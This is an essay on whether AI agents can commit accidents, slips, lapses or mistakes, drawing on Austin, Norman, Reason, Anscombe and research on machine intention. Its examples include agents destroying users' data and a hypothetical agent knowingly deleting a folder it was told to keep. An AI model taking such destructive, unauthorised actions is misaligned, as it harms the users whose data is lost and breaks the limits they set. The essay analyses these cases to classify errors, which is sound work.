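# Can a machine learning system have an accident, a slip or a mistake?

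## The claim, and the difference between an accident, a slip, a lapse and a mistake

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a web browser. Agents write software, clean up disks and manage databases, and occasionally one destroys files that its user wanted to keep. Companies and journalists tend to call such a loss an accident or a mistake. Some people object that nothing an AI system does is accidental, because every output comes from its program, its training or its probabilities.

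The claim surfaced in 2026 after an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude deleted the database of a company called PocketOS. Plugged In's *Ctrl + AI + Delete* granted that an AI system can reason badly, but held that "it can't do something 'by accident'", since the agent deleted the data because it took deletion to be the right step. Other writers use such words more loosely. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, used "mistake" for almost any wrong output. They thought the mistakes of models at the time were odder than human ones, because they were scattered across topics and stated as confidently as right answers. These positions may not conflict, since "accident" and "mistake" name different failures and a system might be capable of one and not the other.

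### One deleted folder

ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* describes how an agent deleted everything after Tassos M, a photographer in Greece, asked it to sort through some files. We can't tell the cause from that outcome alone, as a simpler invented case shows.

A user asks an agent to free disk space by deleting old client folders, but to keep the one the auditors still need. That folder is clients-b, and clients-a can be deleted. By evening, the auditors' files are gone. Here are four ways this could have happened.

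- **Accident.** The agent works out which folder to delete and issues the right command, naming clients-a. Between its last check and the deletion, another program swaps the names of the two folders.
- **Slip.** The agent's written plan says to delete clients-a. The command that follows names clients-b.
- **Lapse.** Early in the session the agent correctly marks clients-b as the folder to keep. Two hundred steps later that instruction has dropped out of the text the model can read, and the agent clears the folder along with the rest.
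- **Mistake.** An out-of-date note on the disk says that the auditors need clients-a. The agent believes the note, plans to delete clients-b and does exactly that.

In a fifth history, the agent notes in its reasoning that the user said to keep clients-b and that the disk is still too full, then deletes the folder anyway. This is a violation, which is a departure from a rule that the agent represents as applying to it.

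The user has lost the same files in each history, and in every history except the accident, the command that caused the loss is also the same. Human errors are similarly hard to classify from the result alone. *Reducing number entry errors* gives the example of a spreadsheet number with an extra decimal point. The cell looks the same whether the typist thought the extra point was harmless (a mistake), hit the key twice (a slip), or wanted to hide something in the accounts (a violation).

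### Austin's two donkeys

The best-known attempt to separate an accident from a mistake is a footnote in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. Two neighbours keep their donkeys in the same field, and one of them decides to shoot his own. In the first version, he shoots the donkey he aimed at, then discovers that it was his neighbour's. In the second, he aims at his own donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he hits his neighbour's. Austin asks whether the man should say, in each case, that he shot the donkey by mistake or by accident.

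Austin left the answer to the reader, and most readers agree that the first donkey died by mistake and the second by accident. In the first case, the man's shot went where he aimed it, but he was wrong about which donkey he was aiming at. In the second, his belief was correct and his aim was good, but the situation changed between the decision and the result. By the same reasoning, the misleading note in the folder case leads to a mistake, and the swapped names lead to an accident.

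Austin observed that people who are flustered or anxious to escape blame will say either "accident" or "mistake", but that a story or two is enough to get everyone to agree that the words differ. He thought they differ because excuses pick out breakdowns in different parts of the "machinery" of acting: taking in intelligence, appreciating the situation, invoking principles, planning, and controlling the execution. An excuse identifies the part that failed, but it seldom clears the speaker altogether. *Responsibility for mistakes* (2013), which begins from Austin's donkey example, points out that both excuses concede causal responsibility for the harm, since the speaker first admits "Yes, I broke your vase" and then offers the excuse.

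Austin said that ordinary language is not the last word and that theory can improve on it; he asked only that theorists start there. Rudrum (2013), in *Shooting a donkey*, doubted that Austin's oppositions always hold up. He tested the one between an accident and a mistake on Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, in which a fatal accident leads to a mistake that shapes the plot, and concluded that the events both challenge and vindicate Austin. Real incidents are often chains of this kind, which is a reason to apply the words to single steps and not to a whole disaster.

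### Planning, storage and execution

Austin's pair leaves out a large class of failures, in which the man knows which donkey is his and neither animal moves, but he still shoots the wrong one. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 such incidents, about 200 of them from his own collection, and defined a slip as the performance of an action that the person did not intend.

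In Norman's account, a skilled action depends on schemas, organised units of memory that can each direct a piece of behaviour. An intention activates a high-level schema, which activates lower ones for the parts of the action. Each lower schema fires when conditions match its trigger, so the person need not attend to the details. Norman's example is driving to the fish store by a route that is almost the same as the route home. The turn-off needs its own schema, and if that schema is too weak when the driver reaches the junction, the driver follows the stronger habit and arrives "home, fishless", even though nothing was wrong with the plan. Norman set aside bad goals and bad decisions at the start, and listed them in his classification as errors that are not slips.

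In his book *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason set out the wider scheme that safety researchers now use. It has three stages, in which a person forms a plan, holds it in memory until the time comes, and carries it out. A mistake is a failure of planning, a lapse is a failure of storage, and a slip is a failure of execution. In a later chapter, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason added monitoring, the periodic check that things are going as intended, and noted that an omission can start at any of these points. The everyday examples below come from Norman, Reason and Austin.

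| Kind | What fails | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Planning | During a flu epidemic a doctor takes a child's meningitis for flu |
| Lapse | Storage | Someone comes home to find the letter they meant to post still on the hall table |
| Slip | Execution | Someone throws a dirty shirt into the toilet and not into the laundry basket |
| Violation | Compliance with a known rule | A driver breaks the speed limit |
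| Accident | Something outside the agent's decision | The donkeys move as the shot goes off |

Reason distinguished violations from errors because a violator means to break the rule. In Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the typical violator, unlike a saboteur, does not intend the harm that results. British Rail forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together, but some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed at that moment. Shunters therefore stood between the wagons, and every year some of them died. Reason adds that the breach alone need not hurt anyone, and that the deaths come from errors made during it.

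"Accident" has more than one sense in this literature. Reason's 1990 definition of error, reproduced in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course, covers planned activities that miss their intended outcome, except where the failure is due to "the intervention of some chance agency". That exception roughly matches the case of the second donkey. But writers on safety, including Reason, also call any event with serious consequences an accident, whatever its cause, so a train crash caused by a driver's slip counts as one. A person who says that an AI system "accidentally" deleted a database may mean either sense, or only that nobody wanted it to happen. The narrow sense, a bad outcome produced by something outside the agent's decision, contrasts with slips, lapses and mistakes. "Error" can then cover any unwanted departure from a standard.

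Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, quotes a definition by the researchers Senders and Moray under which an action can be an error by any of three standards: the actor did not intend it, it went against a set of rules or an outside observer's wishes, or it took the task beyond accepted limits. Only the first refers to the actor's intention.

The kinds are less clearly separated than they appear in the table. Norman classed "mode errors" as slips. An example is typing text into an editor that is waiting for commands. In one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" in the wrong mode destroyed the whole manuscript. Norman said that the intention and the movements were fine in such cases, and that the fault lay in how the person had classified the situation. That misclassification is a false belief, and a plan based on a false belief is a mistake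 in the sense used for the first donkey. Norman also classed forgotten intentions as slips, while later writers call them lapses.

Sorting errors this way is still useful because people catch some kinds more often than others. Panko describes a 1984 study in which the psychologist Allwood watched students solve mathematical problems and counted 327 errors. Six in ten were errors of execution, such as a wrong calculation, and the students caught 83% of these unprompted. Skipped steps made up only 9% of the total, but the students caught none of them. Each kind therefore made up 29% of the errors left in the finished work.

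The size of the damage is a poor guide to the kind of error. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route where he normally drove a single-decker, and six people died. Reason treats this as an ordinary intrusion of habit, the same kind of error as driving home without stopping to buy the fish. He complains that managers, journalists and lawyers assume a terrible result must have come from a huge blunder.

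*State of science*, a review of thinking about human error, says that the term's simplicity may be a curse, with unintended consequences for safety and justice, and reports a movement away from the "old view". The classification helps identify which step failed, but it was never a complete theory of why disasters happen.

### How an agent produces an action

To identify which step failed in a machine, we need to know its steps. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then chooses a token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This draw is called sampling, and raising a setting called temperature makes it more random. The model's policy is the mapping from each situation to the probabilities of all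 possible outputs.

In the folder case, the agent is halfway through writing its command, and the text so far ends in "clients-". To use invented figures, the model might give "a" a probability of 0.98, "b" a probability of 0.015, and everything else the remaining 0.005. With the same model and the same text, the agent would then delete the right folder on most runs and the wrong one on about three runs in 200.

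The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, then train it on tasks, adjusting the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

They also depend on the context, which is the text the model can read when it produces its next output: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation and the results of earlier steps. An agent may keep notes in a file, but those affect the next token only once they are loaded into the context. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, about the company's programming agent, defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens for one call to the model, input and output together, and warns that an agent could fill it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Long sessions therefore require choosing what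 to cut or condense.

Most current agents also write out reasoning before they act. This reasoning becomes part of the context, so writing "clients-a is safe to delete" makes an agent more likely, but not certain, to issue a command that deletes clients-a.

A model can delete something only by writing a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies its arguments. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, reads the call, runs it on a real computer and adds the result to the context. Then the model runs again. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the Codex harness as a loop of this kind, with extra features for managing the context, some of which OpenAI added after users reported bugs. One turn of conversation can include many rounds of the loop, and OpenAI explains that the prompt for the next turn includes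 the messages and tool calls from previous turns. An error in an early round can therefore become part of the model's input in every later round.

A deletion can therefore go wrong in several ways. The text in the context may be false or missing, sampling may produce an improbable token, the harness or the hardware may fail, or the disk may change after the command is sent but before it runs. Engineers' classifications cover the same kinds of failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws on 397 failure records from the research literature and 1,196 episodes from the code-hosting site GitHub. The causes it names include misunderstood goals, incomplete plans, invalid parameters, stale memory and infrastructure changes outside the model. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failures into reasoning, control flow (such as stopping too early or repeating a step) and action. Its distinction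 between reasoning and action is close to Reason's distinction between planning and execution, but it is based on where the failure appears in the record of a run, not on what the agent had set out to do.

### Four arguments that an AI system does nothing by accident

People who deny that these failures are accidents have different reasons, which they seldom spell out. The reasons can be set out step by step as four arguments.

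**The program argument** is the oldest and applies to any computer.

1. A computer system does only what its builders' instructions make it do.
2. Whatever does only what its instructions make it do does nothing by accident.
3. An AI system is a computer system.
4. Therefore an AI system does nothing by accident, and any error belongs to the people who wrote the instructions.

James Lewis, in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis, comes close to making the whole claim. "Machines don't have intent. They have instructions," he writes, and he attributes an AI tool's errors to either faulty code or a missing rule for writing it. Lewis accepts that self-driving cars make mistakes, but he objects to any wording that moves liability off the programmer. In the headline he would prefer, a company "accidentally miscodes" its tool, which attributes the accident to people. Blunter versions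 are easy to find. In *It Can Only Be Attributable to Human Error*, elmerdata.ai wrote that an agent that wiped a live system and its backups "executed exactly as designed". A forum commenter, recapitated, held that computers make no mistakes "short of a floating point bug", a fault in how a machine handles decimal numbers.

**The policy argument** is specific to systems that produce their outputs by sampling.

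1. In every situation a language model assigns a probability to each possible output.
2. Every output it produces is a draw from those probabilities.
3. An output could be an accident of the model's only if it came from somewhere other than the model's own probabilities.
4. Therefore no output is an accident of the model's, and the rare bad one is as much its own doing as the common good one.

On this argument, the three runs in 200 that delete clients-b express the policy as faithfully as the other 197. Andrej Karpathy, then an AI researcher at OpenAI, is the closest to a named proponent of this view, based on a December 2023 remark quoted in Willison (2023). He was discussing hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, and said that in a sense "hallucination is all LLMs do". He called the models dream machines and said that a false output looks like a bug but is "just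 the LLM doing what it always does". He did not go nearly as far as the general conclusion. The Decoder reported that he accepted that hallucination is a problem in assistants built on such models and saw room to reduce it.

**The optimisation argument** looks further back, to how the probabilities came about.

1. Training changes a model's weights so that outputs which score well become more probable.
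2. A trained model's tendencies to act are therefore products of selection.
3. What selection has produced is there for a reason, and what is there for a reason is not accidental.
4. Therefore nothing that a trained model does is accidental.

On this view, if an agent deletes folders rashly, training must have rewarded rash deletion or some habit that includes it. The argument has no obvious named defender in this general form, but it is still worth considering because it doesn't depend on chance or on a programmer having written the line of code that caused the deletion.

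According to **the no-intention argument**, a machine learning system can't have an accident because there is nobody there to have one. The other three arguments reach the same conclusion from the opposite premise, that every output is too much the system's own, or its builders' own, to be accidental.

1. To do something by accident, or by a slip, a lapse or a mistake, is to fall short of something one intended or believed.
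2. An AI system intends nothing and believes nothing.
3. Therefore an AI system does nothing by accident, and makes no slips, lapses or mistakes either.

The argument implies just as directly that the system does nothing on purpose. Someone who accepts it cannot say that the agent meant to delete the folder, and so cannot agree with Plugged In, whose commentary credits the agent with a belief, if only one made of "ones and zeros".

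Lewis asserts the part of the second premise that concerns intention. In *Just noise in the neurons*, von Csefalvay supports the rest, arguing that a language model has no mental states and perceives no world that it could misperceive. On this view, false output is simply wrong, in the way a regression model can be wrong. Neither draws the full conclusion, and von Csefalvay's "wrong" still allows the umbrella term "error". More surprisingly, Reason supports the first premise. To classify an action, he first asks whether there was a prior intention to act. If there was none, he does not look for a slip or a mistake, because he counts what happened as an involuntary action or an automatism, not an error.

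## Whether a system needs intentions before it can act by accident

The no-intention argument makes two claims. The first is that the words "accident", "slip" and "mistake" apply only where there is an intention or belief to fall short of. The second is that AI systems have neither. Philosophers of action have worked on the first claim for decades, almost always with people in mind. Work on the second is newer, and much of it tries to define intention precisely enough to look for it in a machine.

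### One act under several descriptions

The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that a single event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of someone who turns on a light and alerts a burglar by doing so. The person did only one thing, but turned on the light intentionally and alerted the burglar unintentionally. It counts as an action, rather than something that merely happened, because at least one description of it matches what the person meant to do.

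Davidson's example is a naval officer who sinks the *Bismarck* because he believes the approaching ship is the *Tirpitz*. He intentionally sank the approaching ship but did not intentionally sink the *Bismarck*. The officer hit what he aimed at but misidentified it, so his error is a mistake, like that of the man who shot his neighbour's donkey thinking it was his own.

This undermines Plugged In's inference from the PocketOS case that the agent can't have deleted the data by accident because it took deletion to be the right step. The officer also took firing to be the right step, and he fired deliberately, but it doesn't follow that he sank the *Bismarck* deliberately. In the same way, an agent might deliberately delete a volume (a section of storage) without deliberately destroying a company's only copy of its records. Plugged In could fairly reply that such a case is a "mistake" and not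 an "accident", but that would concede that the agent can do something it did not mean to do.

Anscombe and Davidson held that every action is intentional under some description. If they are right, a thing that intends nothing performs no actions, and so does nothing by accident. It can still be in an accident, as a parked car is when a tree falls on it. Some philosophers find this view too strict, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes views on which simple organisms act without having any mental representations. But even on a looser notion of action, a slip is a departure from a plan, so anyone who says that a language model slipped has to say what plan it departed from.

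### The shopping list

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe imagined a man who goes around town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. By the end, the list and the detective's notes may be identical. But if both say butter and the man has bought margarine, his error is "in the performance", and he can't put it right by crossing out "butter" on his list, while the detective's error is in the notes.

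An intention works like the list and a belief works like the notes. Anscombe also described someone who says "now I press button A" while pressing button B. The statement is false, but the fault is in the action. This looks very much like the case of the agent whose plan named clients-a but whose command named clients-b.

The comparison holds only if the agent's written plan works like the shopping list. A language model is first trained to predict text, so "I will delete clients-a" might only be a prediction of what the rest of the document will contain. The plan would then resemble notes that a detective wrote just before the events they describe, and the mismatch would be a wrong prediction rather than a slip.

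Anscombe's example suggests that we can find out by looking at what the agent corrects. If it notices the mismatch and restores clients-b from a backup, it is using its plan as a list, whereas if it edits the plan to say clients-b, it is using the plan as notes. Passing this test requires the agent to compare what it did with what it was trying to do. There is limited evidence that models can do this, although the experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggest that they can sometimes recall earlier internal states.

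### Amaya and the Mehserle shooting

Anscombe's example places the error in performance but doesn't explain how a competent person could make such an error. In *Out of Habit*, Amaya develops an explanation from a real killing.

On 1 January 2009 a police officer, Johannes Mehserle, shot and killed Oscar Grant on a railway platform in Oakland, California. Mehserle had warned Grant that he would use his taser. He pinned Grant down, shouted at his partner to clear the way, drew his gun and fired once. He carried the gun on his right side and the taser on his left, and drawing each took a very different movement. The prosecution thought this made a mix-up unbelievable and called the killing intentional. The defence called it accidental and blamed his training, which had included many hours with the gun and only a few with the taser. The court convicted Mehserle of manslaughter and sentenced him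 to two years in prison.

Amaya thinks both sides misdescribed what happened and that it was a slip. He contrasts it with two other taser incidents. In Chicago in 2009, an officer tased someone he wrongly judged to be attacking him. In Honolulu in 2010, an angry officer tased a suspect for 30 seconds, although the rule limited bursts to five. The first officer had a false belief and the second lost his self-restraint, but unlike Mehserle, both did what they had decided to do.

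Many theories of action imply that when people act on an intention, their beliefs about how to achieve it guide what they do. Amaya calls this principle doxastic guidance and offers Mehserle's case as a counterexample, because he acted on an intention but against his own beliefs about where his taser was. A defender can respond that Mehserle was not acting intentionally, or that he briefly had a false belief, but Amaya argues against both responses.

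**Why a slip is not a mere accident.** Peabody (2005) and Pollard (2006) argued that a slip is not intentional under any description. "Mehserle shot Grant" describes something he did not intend, and "Mehserle subdued a suspect" is too general to capture the error. Amaya answers by describing the action piece by piece. Mehserle drew the weapon from his right holster, held it in both hands and pulled the trigger. He did each of these things intentionally, and doing them was his error.

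A further objection is that an intention can cause a movement in the wrong way. Davidson described a climber who intends to let his falling partner go, which makes him so nervous that he loosens his grip by accident. The climber's intention causes the movement but doesn't guide it. Amaya replies that Mehserle's intention did guide him. He moved back, which suits a taser because tasers don't work at very close range. He fired once, whereas police are trained to fire a gun two or three times. He also drew a weapon rather than an unrelated object such as his wallet. In Amaya's account, the intention and the information active in Mehserle's mind narrowed his options to drawing and firing a weapon but didn't exclude the gun, and habit led him to draw it.

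Amaya also denies that the habit overpowered Mehserle. In the Stroop task, people who have to name the colour of a printed word stumble when the word spells a different colour, even if they know about the effect. But someone who notices a slip coming can usually stop it. There was also no sign that Mehserle was trying to reach his left holster at the time.

Amaya argues that Mehserle's slip was not a momentary false belief that his taser was on his right. A belief combines with a person's other beliefs and affects many kinds of behaviour. Mehserle knew that the two weapons were on opposite sides, so if he had believed the taser was on his right, he would have reached to the left for his gun had he then decided to shoot someone. That is very unlikely. A slip, unlike a false belief, is isolated from the person's other beliefs and behaviour. The wrong action in a slip is also usually the more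 practised one, as in Norman's drive to the fish store.

Slips and false beliefs have different remedies too. Good evidence tends to remove a false belief, but the officers had already received explicit warnings about confusing the two weapons. They never wore their guns during the ten hours of taser training, and at the start of each shift they received one of two holster layouts at random, so they could not build a new habit. Amaya thinks retraining or a physical barrier prevents slips much better than a reminder. People who slip also tend to notice the error at once. Mehserle put his hands to his head and said he had shot Grant.

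Other critics accept much of this but deny that it matters for theories of rational action. Arpaly and Schroeder (2014) hold that habits, unlike beliefs, have no content and so can't make an action reasonable. Amaya answers that a habit can serve as a default, which people follow unless they think of a reason not to, and that relying on a default that has worked before is reasonable under pressure. He also argues, against those who would dismiss slips as glitches, that a process can work normally and still give a bad result, as a good rule of thumb sometimes does.

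Amaya's argument against a false belief is persuasive, but the argument against doxastic guidance is weaker. It assumes that Mehserle knew enough to reach into his right holster intentionally, yet had no belief about which weapon was in it. A critic may think this distinction is too fine. The case also rests on a court record, and Amaya acknowledges that Mehserle's actual state of mind may have been different.

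If Amaya is right, "accident" was the wrong word for the defence to use, and it is also wrong for an agent that plans to delete one folder but names another. On his account, an observer can check for signs of a slip, such as how isolated the error is and whether a more practised action replaced the right one. But he holds that every slip begins with an intention, so whether a machine can slip still depends on whether it can have intentions.

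### A test based on reasons

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that can apply to machines. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been just as happy with a different action that was certain to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

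The formal version uses a causal graph with variables for the agent's decision, for chance events and for utility, which measures how good the result is for the agent. A "setting" fixes all the random background conditions. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes an outcome O in a setting e if three conditions hold:

1. O belongs to a set of outcomes Y. Each outcome in Y has its own set of settings, and e is among the settings for O. Call these sets of settings W.
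2. The agent could have followed another policy π′ such that EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with Y fixed in W).
3. No smaller choice of Y or W satisfies that inequality.

EU is expected utility, calculated from the agent's own model of the world. "Y fixed in W" means that, in the settings W, the outcomes Y take the values they would have had under π, even though the agent follows π′. If π′ is then at least as good as π, producing those outcomes was the agent's reason for preferring π. The third condition excludes outcomes that only accompany the ones that gave the agent its reason.

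Suppose an agent deletes a volume to free disk space, and the volume holds the only copy of some customer records. The agent gets a utility of 10 if space becomes free and 0 if it doesn't. The alternative is to leave the volume alone.

| What is certain to happen anyway | Utility of deleting | Utility of leaving the volume alone | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | |
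| Space becomes free | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| The records disappear | 10 | 0 | No |
| Both | 10 | 10 | Only the free space, which is enough by itself |

Freeing space passes the test because another action certain to free space would have been just as good, but losing the records fails because that alone would not have achieved the agent's goal.

Erasing the volume also meets the definition, since the space would be free if the volume vanished for some other reason. The definition counts necessary means as intended, so a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans. With one command, the agent intentionally erased the volume and unintentionally lost the records, the kind of result Anscombe and Davidson described. As in their view, whether the agent intended what it did depends largely on how the act is described. An analyst who used a single variable, "data destroyed", and drew it as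 the cause of the free space would conclude that the agent intended to destroy the data.

Failing the test does not make the loss an accident, because the agent may have foreseen it. Suppose the agent cares about the records, and losing them lowers its score by 3 points. Deleting the volume is now worth 7, which still beats 0, so the agent deletes it, knowing that the records will be lost. The loss fails the test again, because leaving the volume alone would be worth −3 if the records vanished anyway. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. They call their notion direct intent and contrast it with the indirect intent that lawyers recognise, which includes almost certain side effects. An agent that knew of an instruction to keep the records and deleted them as a side effect would have committed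 a violation, even though it did not intend the loss.

Nobody can determine a language model's utility from its weights, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention. If an observer makes an outcome certain and the agent then changes what it does, the agent counts as having intended that outcome. They prove that this definition agrees with their utility-based one for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its situation and switches policy only when doing so strictly increases its utility.

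They apply this to an agent that other researchers had trained to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end as before. By the behavioural test, the agent had not intended to get the coin, although training had rewarded it for doing so.

Ward and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. The researchers take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user said "banana" but kept hinting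 when the user said "apple".

In another example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test has the awkward implication that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have shifted its priorities from being helpful to avoiding harm.

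The same problem could arise with the deleted volume. If an observer tells the agent that the records are already gone, the agent may stop work and raise the alarm, and the test would wrongly count the loss as intended. Ward and colleagues also show only one exchange for each condition. A model's replies can vary from run to run, so an observer would need many runs to show that the added sentence changed the reply.

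### A measure for agents whose policy is known

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, start from an agent's policy and ask how hard the agent seems to be trying to bring about an event. Their method requires a model of the world that lists the possible states, the available actions and the probability of each result. They use this model to calculate the event's probability under three policies: the one that makes it most likely (P_max), the one that makes it least likely (P_min), and the agent's actual policy (P_agent).

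Scope of agency = P_max − P_min

Intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope of agency measures how much difference the agent could have made. The intention quotient is 1 if the agent did all it could to bring the event about, and 0 if it did all it could to avoid it. The case study draws no conclusion unless the scope is at least 0.5. It then counts a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

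When the agent has written "clients-" and has only the last letter left to write, it gives clients-b a probability of 0.015. It could have made that deletion certain or impossible, so its scope of agency is 1 and its intention quotient is 0.015. That is strong evidence that it was not trying to delete clients-b. This is a problem for the policy argument, because the agent's own probabilities produce the rare bad output but are also evidence that it was aiming at something else.

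In the case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, because by then it could do little to change the outcome. The researchers therefore varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the view was blocked. Over 21 scenarios the average quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope to 0.50, and they concluded that there was evidence the car intended the collision. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) says that he had programmed this car to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it could, so the conclusion was correct. A second car had a quotient of 0.14, which is evidence against intention. A third stayed near 0.53 even after 100 scenarios, and the result was inconclusive.

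The method needs an accurate model of the environment and a policy in a form that software can analyse, which is hard to get for a neural network. It also leaves out the agent's beliefs, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only "incomplete evidence" of intention.

It can also give a different result from the test based on reasons. An agent that always deletes the volume to free space makes the loss of the records certain, so its quotient for that loss is 1, even though the loss is a side effect by Ward and colleagues' definition. Varying the scenario may help. If the disk also held temporary files of the same size, an agent that only wanted space might delete those instead, and its quotient would fall.

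### Intention-like states inside language models

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, looks for intentions in a model's internal workings. In *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he lists five features of human intentions. Intentions direct action and don't just describe the world, so intending to put beer in the fridge is different from believing there is some there. They can concern the next second or the next decade, and they can be detailed or vague. They commit a person to one course of action and resist reconsideration. They also constrain later plans, so someone who intends to meet a friend for lunch won't plan to be out of town that day.

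Williams compares these features with two kinds of internal state that researchers have found in language models. One is the function vector. Given pairs such as rich–poor and young–old, a model can supply the opposites of other words. Eric Todd and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that helps produce this behaviour. When they inserted it while a model was processing the single word "common", the model answered "rare".

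The other comes from research at Anthropic on how Claude writes rhymes. Given a line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, Claude completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". An internal feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the second line. The feature made that ending more likely and influenced the words leading up to it. This is quite close to Anscombe's shopping list. If a model had a similar state for clients-a and then wrote clients-b, we would have a good case for calling the error a slip.

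Williams finds a fairly strong case that these states vary in how far ahead and how abstractly they work, and that they take part in planning. Whether they direct action in the full sense may depend on how they arose, since training might have favoured them for predicting text and not for producing it. They resemble human intentions least in commitment. In his abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he concludes that models have states that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. In a separate paper on AI and art, he and five co-authors go further and argue that some generative models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought an artist needs.

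*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) raises a related doubt about commitment. On many theories, forming an intention closes off other options, even ones that later turn out to be better. A chatbot's training makes it choose approximately optimal outputs, and it isn't clear that this commits it to any particular outcome. An agent that returns to the same written plan for hundreds of steps shows some stability, but it might drop the plan at the next step for no good reason. Cano Córdoba proposes measuring commitment by whether, from some point on, an agent's intention quotient for a goal stays high as long as the goal is neither nearly hopeless nor nearly certain.

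Other sceptics object to the vocabulary as a whole. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan warned against describing AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Ward and colleagues hope to answer this worry by defining "intends" in a way that observers can test. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends a more radical view. If that view is right, the sentence "I will delete clients-a" means nothing as the model's own output, so a command that names clients-b doesn't contradict it.

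The evidence that machine learning systems have intentions is also in doubt. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* criticises inferring a belief or an intention from an internal state that seems to play the right role. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that no established method reliably attributes goals to agents, and so combines behavioural tests with analysis of internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein, however, argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet key conditions for having internal representations.

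More experiments may not end the dispute. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the wider argument, over whether language models have human-like capacities or only match shallow patterns, to deep disagreements about language and cognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of these disagreements that bears directly on intention. Instrumentalists think it is right to attribute mental states to anything whose behaviour is easier to predict that way, and many agents already qualify by that standard. Realists also require the right internal states with the right content, which is why the "rabbit" feature matters to them.

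### What each position implies

If models have intentions in the full sense, all the human words for error apply to them literally. An agent that planned to delete clients-a but named clients-b instead slipped, as Mehserle did. "On purpose" also applies literally, so an agent could knowingly break a rule.

A more modest position, and the one the evidence best supports, is that models have a functional stand-in for intention, some state or pattern of behaviour that serves some of the functions intentions serve in people. This is enough for sorting errors, because an investigator can check whether a command departed from the agent's plan without deciding whether the agent has a mind. But different tests can give different results, as they did for the lost records, so anyone who says that an agent did not intend some harm should say which test they used.

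If models have no intentions of any kind, only designers and users can have accidents or make slips. This view fits cases where a person made the error, as when an engineer types the wrong folder name into a clean-up script. It fits less well with the agent that put clients-b in its command, because no person slipped. The user wanted clients-b kept, and no engineer chose the name. Someone who holds this view can say only that the output was wrong.

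## Accidents from outside the model: faulty hardware, faulty software and changes in the world

The program argument holds that a computer does only what its instructions make it do, and so does nothing by accident. People have made versions of this argument since the early days of electronic computers. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) listed "make mistakes" among the things people said no machine would ever do. He found this a curious complaint, since being unable to make mistakes would not obviously make a machine worse.

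He thought that the complaint, read more sympathetically, confuses two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from its design. An error of conclusion, such as typing a false sentence, is possible only when people attach a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that typed "0 = 1" all day would be making errors of conclusion even if every part worked. A machine that generalized from limited evidence would also make some, because any method of doing so sometimes gives a false result.

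Turing also explained why the complaint sounds right. Philosophers like to discuss abstract machines, which he called "mathematical fictions rather than physical objects". An abstract machine has no physical parts that can fail, so by definition it never makes an error of functioning. A language model can also be treated as an abstract machine, a mathematical function that can't break down. But when a model deletes a folder, a physical computer is running a copy of it under several layers of other software, and any of those layers can fail.

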